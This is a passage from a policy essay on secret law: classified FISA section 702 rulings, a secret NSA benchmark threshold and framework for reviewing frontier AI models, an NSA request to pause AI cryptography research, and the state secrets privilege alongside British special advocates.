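This high rate of appointment covers only a few proceedings a year. The 2015 rule still applies to the far more numerous individual applications, most of which raise questions of fact rather than new law. The 2024 act also requires the court to rule within 60 days of receiving a certification or of appointing an amicus, whichever deadline comes first, unless it finds extraordinary circumstances. That leaves an outside lawyer little time to learn how several agencies' computer systems work.

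Congress also gave some of its leaders the right to attend the court's hearings with staff. The Justice Department then wrote procedures that bar these observers from taking notes and require them to leave for parts of the proceedings. In November 2025, the two senior members of the Senate Judiciary Committee complained about the restrictions.

Both sets of reforms also addressed secrecy. Since 2015 the director of national intelligence has had to review every ruling that contains a significant interpretation of law and publish as much of it as possible. The law now gives the director 180 days to do so. The director's office, ODNI (2025), released the ruling of March 18, 2025 with redactions on September 12, 178 days after the court issued it. Under the current rule, the public would have learned of the phone-records interpretation within months if the court had written an opinion.

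### The ruling of March 17, 2026

On March 17, 2026, the court approved another year of collection under section 702 but objected to the agencies' software. The opinion is still classified, and outsiders know of it only through anonymous sources, hints from legislators who have read it, and unclassified talking points that the administration sent to Congress.

The dispute is over whether filtering search results counts as a new search. Suppose an FBI analyst looks up a foreign suspect, gets several thousand messages, and uses a filter to show only the suspect's exchanges with one correspondent in Ohio. If the filter only sorts results, the analyst needs no further permission. If it runs a new search for an American's communications, the analyst has to record a justification and get approval, and the Justice Department has to audit the search. The government did not regard the filters as searches,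 according to *Powerful surveillance program faces obstacles as renewal deadline looms*, a Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald.

The court reportedly disagreed. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the judge ordered the agencies to re-engineer the filters to follow the rules for searches about Americans. The official talking points are much vaguer, saying only that the agencies' approach "could present deficiencies".

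The FBI had run into the same difficulty before. Since 2014 one of its main systems had included a "participants filter" that let analysts pick out people in contact with a surveillance target. A Justice Department reviewer noticed it on a visit to a field office in August 2024. The department concluded in February 2025 that using the filter amounted to a new search, told the court, and had the FBI switch it off until engineers rebuilt it. The law requires the court to judge the agencies' procedures by how they work in practice, but the court had approved those procedures repeatedly over ten years without knowing what this filter did.

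PCLOB's staff think the filter probably did minimal harm to privacy, because it nearly always showed analysts messages that their first search had already found. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by the institute where Goitein works, stresses that nobody counted or audited these searches, so the FBI's reported improvements rest on incomplete data. The two points are compatible, and the staff accept in their report that no one can now reconstruct how often analysts used the filter. The FBI reported 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025, but that figure is also too low if the newer filters ran searches that nobody logged.

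Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told the Post that the ruling was a sign "that the oversight system is working". To a degree it was, because a court that hears mostly from the government ruled against it on a technical point that affected several agencies. It is unclear who raised the problem with the court. PCLOB's record of amici stops with the 2025 certifications, so the ruling cannot yet be credited to the outside lawyers.

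The Justice Department decided to appeal, Nextgov/FCW reported in April (*DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power*, 2026). Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon who sits on the intelligence committee, treated this as a break with tradition, saying in a speech published by his office (2026) that governments used to work with the court to fix such problems. That is not quite right, since the first Trump administration appealed the 2018 ruling on the FBI's searches. It lost in July 2019 and then changed the rules. *Summary* (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019) records that officials released both courts' opinions that October. An appeal is an ordinary use of the system, but in 2026 Congress was being asked to renew the law while the ruling was secret and under challenge.

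### The missed deadline

On April 30 the Republican chairman and the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, asked the administration to publish the opinion within 15 days. Their letter said they wanted it to inform the debate on renewing section 702. Senator Ron Wyden obtained the letter from them and read it into the Senate's official record, and it appears in his office's *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) points out that some reporters confused this ruling with a different secret interpretation of section 702 that Wyden has warned about. The letter had no legal force, and the administration did not release the opinion by May 15.

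The 180-day statutory deadline for declassifying the ruling has legal force. In July Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, answered "Yes" when asked in writing whether he would meet it. Jay Clayton, who as director of national intelligence is responsible for publishing the ruling, had said only that the government was working hard on it. The deadline passed on September 13. In October, Wyden and another Democratic senator, Adam Schiff, gave both men until November 6 to explain the delay and name the officials responsible, according to VPNLab.io's (2026) summary of WIRED's reporting, *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling*.

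The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act on October 7. The director's office agreed on October 15 to handle the request quickly. The office then ignored two emails asking about progress, according to EPIC's complaint as described in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026). EPIC sued on November 24, and the opinion was still secret on November 28.

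The lawsuit may force an answer without producing the full text. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold properly classified material, and the duty to publish court rulings also allows redactions to protect sources and methods. A judge could still order the office to release the legal reasoning and black out the technical details, as the office did with the 2025 ruling.

That earlier release makes the delay harder to excuse. The same administration published a ruling about the same programme, including a passage on the FBI's participants filter, two days before the deadline. The new ruling may contain more sensitive material, or the pending appeal may have complicated the review, but officials have given neither explanation in public. The delay also suits them, because they want Congress to renew section 702 and the ruling might lose them votes. Senator Dick Durbin, who has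 read the new ruling, told colleagues in June that it would change their view of the court's role and of Americans' rights.

The reforms of 2015 and 2024 led to more argument before the court, but they left publication to the official who oversees the agencies the court criticised. If the enforcement authority's director decided when to release rulings against it, the company whose data centre was closed could expect to wait longest for the rulings that embarrassed the authority. It would be safer to let the judges publish a redacted version themselves once the deadline had passed, and leave it to the authority to object to particular passages.

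### Surveillance after the law's repeal

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026. It had been due to expire on April 20. Congress postponed the date but could not agree on a renewal. Many members of both parties wanted to require a warrant before analysts search for Americans' messages, while the administration wanted 18 more months with no changes.

The surveillance continues because, under transition rules that Congress wrote in 2008, any order or directive already in effect stays valid until it expires, and the court's approval of March 17 lasts a year. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying, and that companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits. The surveillance court read similar language the same way in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired. These rules matter because in 2024 two large providers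 told the government that they would stop handing over data at midnight if the law lapsed.

The agencies now collect foreigners' communications under a repealed law and a court ruling that the public cannot read. EPIC slightly overstates the ruling's role in calling it the only legal document keeping the programme going, since the public transition rules also provide part of the legal basis. But the conditions the judge attached to the collection, including anything the agencies must do about their filters, appear only in the secret ruling.

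In the criminal case *United States v. Hasbajrami*, an ordinary court considered the warrant question with an opposing party present. The federal trial judge in New York held that the Constitution generally requires a warrant for section 702 searches that use an American's name or other details. This was the first court to say so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, and the case has been appealed to the Second Circuit. As with the phone records, a defendant or customer who could argue against the government obtained a ruling that the surveillance court had never given.

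By late November Congress had neither renewed nor replaced section 702. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want to renew it before the new Congress takes office in January. One route is to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Wyden and other critics are insisting on a warrant requirement. If Congress votes in December without the opinion, most legislators will decide on the filters without knowing what the judge found.

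If Congress does nothing, the court's approval runs out on March 17, 2027. The government would then generally need a separate order for each target, as under the 1978 model, with a sworn statement of facts for the judge. In June, two Republican committee chairmen, Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. A president can issue such an order without asking the surveillance court, but it could not lawfully override the parts of FISA still in force.

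## The classified threshold for reviewing frontier AI models

The NSA also helps decide which AI models the American government examines before release. President Trump gave it this job on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order concerns frontier models, the most capable ones built so far. Officials worried mainly about hacking. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had discovered its Claude Mythos model could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders could fix them.

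### What the order set up

Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. A benchmark is a set of tasks on which testers score every model, and here the tasks might include finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it. The agencies also had to set a threshold, the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides this after consulting several other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.

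The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* interprets it as giving the director the final decision on every model. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating company can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered, let the government examine the model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The government's access lasts up to 30 days and comes before those partners receive the model. A company that gives partners early access would therefore have to give the government access sooner than news reports suggest, since they often describe the period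 as 30 days before public release.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump refused to sign it in May, hours before the planned ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

According to the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause, standard in such orders, denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that only handing over the model is optional, because the NSA can label a model as covered whether or not its developer takes part.

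### Classified or merely unpublished

The order classifies the benchmarking process, and with it the threshold, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It does not classify the framework or require the White House to publish it, but many people outside the government expected to read it. On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents. Some things may be unclassified, an official told Axios, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A day later, three people familiar with the discussions said the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

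Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. On August 4, officials went through the finished text with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some smaller companies also attended, although a source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that only a handful of companies were there. Companies that were not invited could not find out what the framework required, and outsiders could not tell whether allied governments might count as trusted partners.

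People briefed at the meetings described parts of the text to reporters. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. While the government reviews a model, the company must keep it in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials asked for models that were nearly ready to launch.

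The framework reportedly leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. This exempts the Chinese models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. American developers of open models also avoid a review, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The exclusion may not last, because The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

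If these accounts are right, a developer cannot see the score that the NSA treats as dangerous, and even a company that has read the framework cannot be sure which models it covers.

### The halt to published evaluations

Until June, the government published some of its own tests of leading models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's standards institute. In September 2025, CAISI reported security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, and on May 1, 2026, it published an evaluation of the company's V4 Pro.

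A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, responded to reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing altogether in a letter of June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let the centre keep working and to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers and companies use the findings, and that the DeepSeek reports had warned American businesses away from unsafe products.

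The reported instruction hides test results, which are facts about particular models, so it does not create secret law. But it makes the secret threshold harder to check. If CAISI still published hacking scores, outsiders could compare the models the government held back with the ones it let through, and might notice if a well-connected company got easier treatment. That comparison would also help someone estimate the threshold, which may be one reason for the halt.

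### Is it secret law?

The threshold is a general standard for future models, and NSA officials presumably treat it as binding. Manes and Goitein would therefore count it as secret law, even though it binds only officials. Companies have little reason to object if a model that crosses the threshold only prompts an invitation to share it, since they lose little by not knowing the score. But if officials use the score to decide which releases to block, the threshold resembles the hidden criteria for the No-Fly List.

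Officially, when a model meets the threshold, the government invites its developer to submit it for review but does not require it. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required licences, because it cited no statute allowing them, and that courts would quickly have stopped the attempt. In July a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report carried by ChinaTechNews.com.

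The same report nonetheless describes the administration deciding which organisations could use the newest models, as Anthropic and OpenAI had previously done themselves. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls effectively took both models off the market until Anthropic had strengthened their security. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI launched the model for everyone on July 9, after Axios reported that the administration had approved the launch.

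The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes from these events that the order created an involuntary preapproval system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same argument from the political left, but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, participation will probably be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

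Government contracts are another source of pressure. The Center for American Progress believes that OpenAI took note when officials labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. That seems likely, although the dispute was about contract terms, not reviews before release.

The June events are better evidence of pressure. They show that the government has means of stopping a release outside the framework and is willing to use them. But officials acted against Anthropic before they had finished the framework, and they used export controls, a separate power. The events therefore don't settle how the framework operates, including how the government would treat a company that declined to take part.

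Newer reporting suggests that the reviews themselves have had force. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report of December 6, compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". interstice (2026), who reposted the article on the forum LessWrong, singles out as its most interesting detail that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If that is accurate, the threshold may already work much like a licensing rule. The courts, in which Just Security places its confidence, would then offer little protection, because judges can only stop a measure that someone challenges, and a company that gives way in private has no order to challenge.

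Congress could also make the reviews compulsory later. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that the order rejects licensing but creates the measuring tool a licensing system would need.

### Reasons for hiding the test

Published tasks help companies train models to score just below the limit. They also tend to end up in training data, after which a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers. According to Tech Policy Press, adversaries could also use a public benchmark to work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect.

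These are good reasons to hide the tasks and perhaps the exact passing score. They are much weaker reasons to hide the framework, which mostly covers procedure, such as how a company submits a model and who else gets to see it. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, makes the same distinction. He told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold these "secret, voluntary rules" baffling.

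Officials told The Daily Signal's reporters that the document was secret for national security reasons and because it was still evolving. The second reason is not persuasive, since agencies routinely publish rules and amend them later. National security may justify withholding some passages, such as a description of how companies must store unreleased models, which a thief could use. But officials could black out those passages and publish the rest.

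### No appeal and no statistics

Most of the companies that have read the framework are large. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy therefore helps established firms. A start-up cannot plan a launch around a review whose terms it has not read, and it cannot easily get staff cleared in time to discuss a classified score. Stan also notes that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the text published.

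The choice of trusted partners also leaves room for favouritism. A bank or software company that gets a powerful model a month early can fix its weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving early access to one political party and denying it to the other before an election. With the list of partners secret, outsiders could not rule this out.

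The order provides no way to contest a designation. A developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged a model can complain to the NSA and might sue under another law, but would probably have to argue without knowing the tasks or the score. The order also creates no outside reviewer comparable to the surveillance court or PCLOB. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the deciding official heads an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants to move the work to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", and has co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act to do so.

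The order also does not require the government to publish any statistics. The surveillance court's annual figures are flawed, but they show how often it changes or refuses an application. The government could likewise publish how many AI models it tested, designated and delayed each year without revealing any tasks. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA holds back one model in fifty or one in three.

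### Attempts to get the framework released

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation in Washington, asked four agencies for the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked who was taking part, what the programme's legal authority was, and what terms companies had accepted to join GOLD EAGLE, which the same order had created as a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws. The organisation sued on September 1 and asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would force a quick answer while the case continued. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) asserts that the value of these records "is measured in weeks", because companies were already submitting new models and Congress had to decide by September 30 whether to renew legal protections that GOLD EAGLE relied on.

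In its first release, in mid-September, the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement on producing documents.

On October 30 the government refused to release any of the remaining records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the index that accompanied the refusal, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages:

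| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, internal deliberation and related privileges |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation and related privileges |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same statute, confidential business information |

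The government now treats the framework as a national security secret, although an official implied in August that it was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since then, or it may contain some classified passages. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage", and officials could not separate out any part that was safe to release. It is hard to believe that no part of a document setting out a voluntary procedure could be released safely, and a judge could test the claim by reading the seven pages in private.

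The government pointed only to the draft order for the programme's legal basis. The order reportedly includes a discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel about authorities. As with the boat strikes, the public cannot read the legal reasoning behind a programme that is already running. Judge Engelmayer's ruling in the boat strikes case may help Protect Democracy somewhat, because he refused to protect an opinion as internal deliberation once officials had adopted it as policy. The same argument could apply to the framework, since the White House has called it complete, but it would not overcome the claim that the document is classified.

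The 28 messages run from June 25 to September 17 and name the partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release, so officials were applying the system more than a month before they finished writing the rules. The first is dated the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, though the index does not identify the companies involved. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal by November 6.

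Congress has not obtained a public version either. The Center for American Progress reports that several senators wrote to the administration with questions about the framework. The Center wants any future power to restrict models to come with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covers or who may read it.

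On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". It will consult consumers and public interest groups, but it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is therefore a coordinating body inside the executive branch, which makes it a poor substitute for an outside check. Clayton's office had just missed the deadline for publishing the surveillance ruling of March 17.

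### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. According to Faisal's summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the agency wanted a small team that worked closely with it to do any further research. The companies had received the request weeks earlier.

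According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI in the summer that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

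Anthropic and OpenAI responded on December 5 with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they believed posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

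In this case the affected companies know the evidence because they produced it, but no one else who relies on encryption or studies it can see it. A university mathematician working on the same problem cannot tell which line of research alarmed the NSA, so cannot avoid it or argue that it is harmless. Explaining the concern in detail might show an attacker where to look, so there is a strong case for keeping the findings secret for a while. The NSA issued a public warning and guidelines on upgrading encryption, which lets organisations protect themselves without learning what the companies found.

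But the agency could have announced the request without describing any weakness. Instead the public learned of it from unnamed sources, and without those leaks it would have been a deep secret in Pozen's sense. Because this was a request and not an order, the NSA did not have to cite a law or persuade a judge. The companies could have refused or objected publicly, but they depend on the government's goodwill to win contracts and release their next models.

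## Secret evidence in court: the state secrets privilege and cleared advocates

When someone challenges a secret measure in court, the judge must decide how to handle evidence that the challenger isn't allowed to see. In most lawsuits against the American government, officials can remove the evidence from the case, so neither side may use it. British courts let the government rely on such evidence, but a lawyer with security clearance contests it while the affected person stays outside the room.

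### The accident report that no judge read

On October 6, 1948, an engine of a B-29 bomber caught fire during a flight to test secret electronic equipment, and the plane crashed near Waycross, Georgia. Six of the nine crew members and three of the four civilian observers died. The civilians' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crewmen. The secretary of the Air Force refused because the plane had been on "a highly secret mission". The trial judge ordered the government to hand over the documents so that the court could check this claim. The government declined, so the judge treated its negligence as proven and awarded damages.

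The U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), overturned the award and set out how the state secrets privilege works. Only the government can claim or waive the privilege. The head of the department that controls the information must make a formal claim after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military secrets. If the other side badly needs the evidence, the judge should examine the claim more closely, but no need can overcome the privilege once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. The lawsuit continues with whatever evidence is left.

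A judge has to check the claim without exposing the secret. The justices borrowed a method from the right against self-incrimination. A witness who refuses to answer a question does not have to confess to a crime to show that the answer would be incriminating, because the judge can usually infer the danger from the question and its setting. Similarly, a judge can infer from the circumstances that a document contains secrets, and should then not insist on reading it, even alone. The justices reasoned that a report on a plane testing secret equipment probably mentioned the equipment, so they upheld the claim without seeing the report. They also noted that the Air Force had offered to let the widows question the survivors, and that nothing suggested the equipment had caused the crash.

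The Court insisted that judges must not leave control over evidence to "the caprice of executive officers". But a judge who has not read a document is unlikely to catch a false description of it. Fisher (2007), a specialist in presidential power, objects to courts automatically accepting such claims when the government has an interest in the outcome.

The justices did accept that when the government prosecutes someone, it must disclose evidence that could help the defence or let the defendant go. They saw no such duty towards the widows, because the government was only defending itself against their lawsuit. A company whose data centre the enforcement authority had closed would fall in between, because it would be suing, but only in response to the authority's action. If the courts treated the company like the widows, the authority could close the data centre on the engineer's word and then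 keep the engineer's report out of the lawsuit.

### What the report contained

The widows settled for 75% of the original award. In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, learned online that the Air Force had declassified its old accident records, and ordered the Waycross file. The Center for Effective Government's *Government Lied in Landmark Secrecy Case* (2003) describes more than 250 pages that traced the crash to poor maintenance and training. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the records mentioned "secret electronic gear" without details.

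The families went back to court, arguing that Air Force officials had lied about the report and so cost the widows a quarter of their money. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, government lawyers replied that details that seem trivial now might have been sensitive half a century earlier. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against the families. In *Herring v. United States*, Judge Ruggero Aldisert (2005) wrote that to reopen a finished case, they had to prove that an officer of the court had intentionally committed a fraud that was aimed at the court and actually deceived it.

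The outcome depended largely on the word "its". The secretary had sworn that it would be harmful to disclose "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The families took "its" to refer to the electronic equipment, which the report barely mentioned. The judges thought it more naturally referred to the aircraft, and a report on the crash was bound to contain information about how a B-29 worked. The widows' lawyers had read the sentence that way in the 1950s. Since the statement could be true on that reading, the judges found no perjury and therefore no fraud.

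In a footnote, Aldisert added that the report had named the squadron running the project and disclosed that the project needed a bomber able to fly at 20,000 feet or higher. He thought a judge could hardly tell which of these details a Soviet spy would have wanted. This is a fair defence of the officials' honesty but a weak reason for withholding the whole report. Someone who had read it at the time could have blacked out the squadron's name and let the widows see why the engine caught fire. The appeals court decided only that nobody had been proven to have lied about the report, not whether it had deserved protection.

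### Cases that end before they start

The privilege kept some documents out of the widows' case, but courts have since used it to end entire lawsuits. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men sued a Boeing subsidiary for allegedly planning secret CIA flights that took them to prisons abroad. They alleged that interrogators tortured them there. The government, which the men had not sued, joined the case to claim the privilege.

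The federal appeals court in San Francisco dismissed the suit by six votes to five, before the company had answered the complaint. The majority was willing to assume that the men could make their case from public material. But it thought the company's defence and both sides' questioning of witnesses would repeatedly come close to secrets about the CIA's dealings with companies and foreign governments. It thought no precaution would make the risk of disclosure acceptable. The dissenters wanted the trial judge to go through the evidence piece by piece and dismiss the case only if too little remained.

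The dissenters' method is closer to the one the Supreme Court used in 1953. Courts had long refused to hear a few suits that were entirely about secret matters, such as a claim for payment under a spy's contract, but the majority in San Francisco applied the privilege to evidence that nobody had yet requested. Although the privilege is a rule about evidence, it protected the CIA's contractor from these plaintiffs much as immunity would have. The majority suggested that the executive or Congress could still compensate them.

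In *United States v. Zubaydah*, decided in March 2022, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could use the state secrets privilege to avoid confirming the location of a secret CIA prison. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation into the prison. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA held him in Poland, but the justices ordered his request dismissed. They reasoned that confirmation by people who had worked for the CIA would do more damage than press reports, because foreign agencies cooperate with the CIA on the understanding that it will keep their work together secret. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, arguing that a widely known fact was no longer a secret and that the government mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment.

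In *FBI v. Fazaga*, three Muslim men in California alleged that the FBI had sent an informant into their mosques to spy on people because of their religion. FISA, the surveillance law of 1978, allows a judge to examine secret surveillance material privately and decide whether the surveillance was lawful. The appeals court in San Francisco had held that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege, so that a judge could decide the case instead of dismissing it. In a unanimous opinion by Justice Samuel Alito, the Supreme Court disagreed, because nothing in the statute took the privilege away. The Court left open whether the lower courts should dismiss the men's claims.

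After *Fazaga*, a court set up to review secret enforcement may need more than a law that requires judges to examine classified evidence in private. The law would also have to make clear that the government cannot withdraw the evidence by claiming the privilege.

### The deportation flights

On March 15, 2025, the Trump administration was using the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, to deport Venezuelans it accused of belonging to a gang. Two planes took off from Texas while Judge James Boasberg was holding an emergency hearing in Washington. He then ordered the government not to remove anyone under that law. Hours later, officials handed the passengers over to a prison in El Salvador.

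*J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts how the government kept changing its reasons for withholding flight details from Judge Boasberg. He wanted to know when the planes had taken off, left American airspace and landed, when the passengers had changed custody, and how many there were. At the first hearing, the government's lawyer mentioned possible national security issues and offered to give details in private, but had nothing to report once Boasberg disconnected the public phone line. Two days later, another lawyer refused to share the details even with the judge alone and would not say whether they were classified. The government then agreed to answer privately if ordered to, but a few hours before the answers were due, it announced that it might claim the state secrets privilege.

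The government's next filing came from an immigration officer in Texas, who understood that cabinet secretaries were considering the matter. *Reynolds* requires the personal judgment of a department head, so Boasberg demanded a statement from someone who had taken part in the discussions. The government then formally claimed the privilege. By then, the secretary of state had reposted a three-minute video of the operation showing the planes, the runway and many of the prisoners' faces.

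*Plaintiffs' Response to Defendants' Invocation of the State Secrets Privilege* (ACLU of D.C., 2025) argued that Judge Boasberg already had the information he needed. Boasberg doubted the claim of privilege but decided he could do without the withheld facts, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. The government itself had conceded, in its notice claiming the privilege, that officials transferred the passengers after his written order. On April 16, 2025, he found probable cause to hold the government in criminal contempt. The Supreme Court had cancelled his order nine days earlier, ruling that the men had sued in the wrong court, but people must obey an order until a court overturns it.

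The privilege therefore did not stop the inquiry, and the later appeals have been about whether a judge may investigate contempt at all. A divided three-judge appeals panel ordered an end to the proceedings in April 2026 (CBS News, *Appeals court shuts down criminal contempt probe over deportation flights*). The full court heard three hours of argument on September 29 and often seemed sceptical of the government's position, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026). The judges gave no date for a ruling.

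Boasberg could work around the privilege because flight trackers, journalists and the government's own publicity had supplied the missing information. The widows had no such sources, and the company in the data-centre case wouldn't either, since nobody outside the authority would know what the engineer had reported.

### How a special advocate works

A judge normally may not rely on material that one side has never seen. In Britain's closed material procedures, however, the judge may base a decision on evidence that the government withholds from the other party. Britain introduced these procedures for some immigration cases in 1997 and later for a few other kinds, including challenges to control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. *The Special Advocate* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2023) explains that the Justice and Security Act extended them to ordinary civil claims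 in 2013.

A special advocate contests the secret evidence. The High Court's *Al Libi v Home Office* (2026) defines special advocates as security-cleared lawyers appointed by the Law Officers (the ministers who are the government's chief legal advisers) to represent the excluded party's interests in the closed part of the case.

The government must first get a declaration from the court that it may apply to withhold material in the case. In October 2025, for example, a judge made such a declaration in a case brought by a Mr Ansari. Police had detained and questioned him and copied his phone. The judge also refused to stop the police from sifting through the phone's contents before the trial. A special advocate then joined the case to represent Ansari's interests, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2026).

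The advocate first reads the open papers and talks to the excluded person and their ordinary lawyers. At this stage they can all only guess at the secret case, so the excluded person has to explain anything that might conceivably look suspicious. Once the government hands over the closed material, the advocate may not communicate with the excluded person or their lawyers about the case without the court's permission. The government learns of any request for permission, so asking a question can reveal the advocate's line of argument. The excluded person can still send written messages, but the advocate can only acknowledge them.

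After reading the secret file, the advocate argues that some of it need not be secret or that the government could summarize it for the affected person. If the judge agrees, the government can still withhold the material, but the judge may stop it from relying on that material or make it concede the point. At the closed hearing, the advocate questions the government's witnesses and argues about how much the evidence proves. The judge then writes an open judgment and usually also a closed one that the affected person cannot read.

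In the data-centre case, a special advocate could point out that the dates in the engineer's report do not match those in the intercepted message, or ask whether the engineer had access to the training code. These are advantages over a hearing that only the authority attends. Unlike the outside lawyers in the American surveillance court, a special advocate also argues for a particular person and can dispute the facts. But the advocate could not ask the two managers which project they were discussing.

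In the Afghan injunction case, special advocates' questions in closed hearings helped persuade the trial judge to lift the order, but the advocates could not stop the Court of Appeal from restoring it.

### Why advocates have called the system unfair

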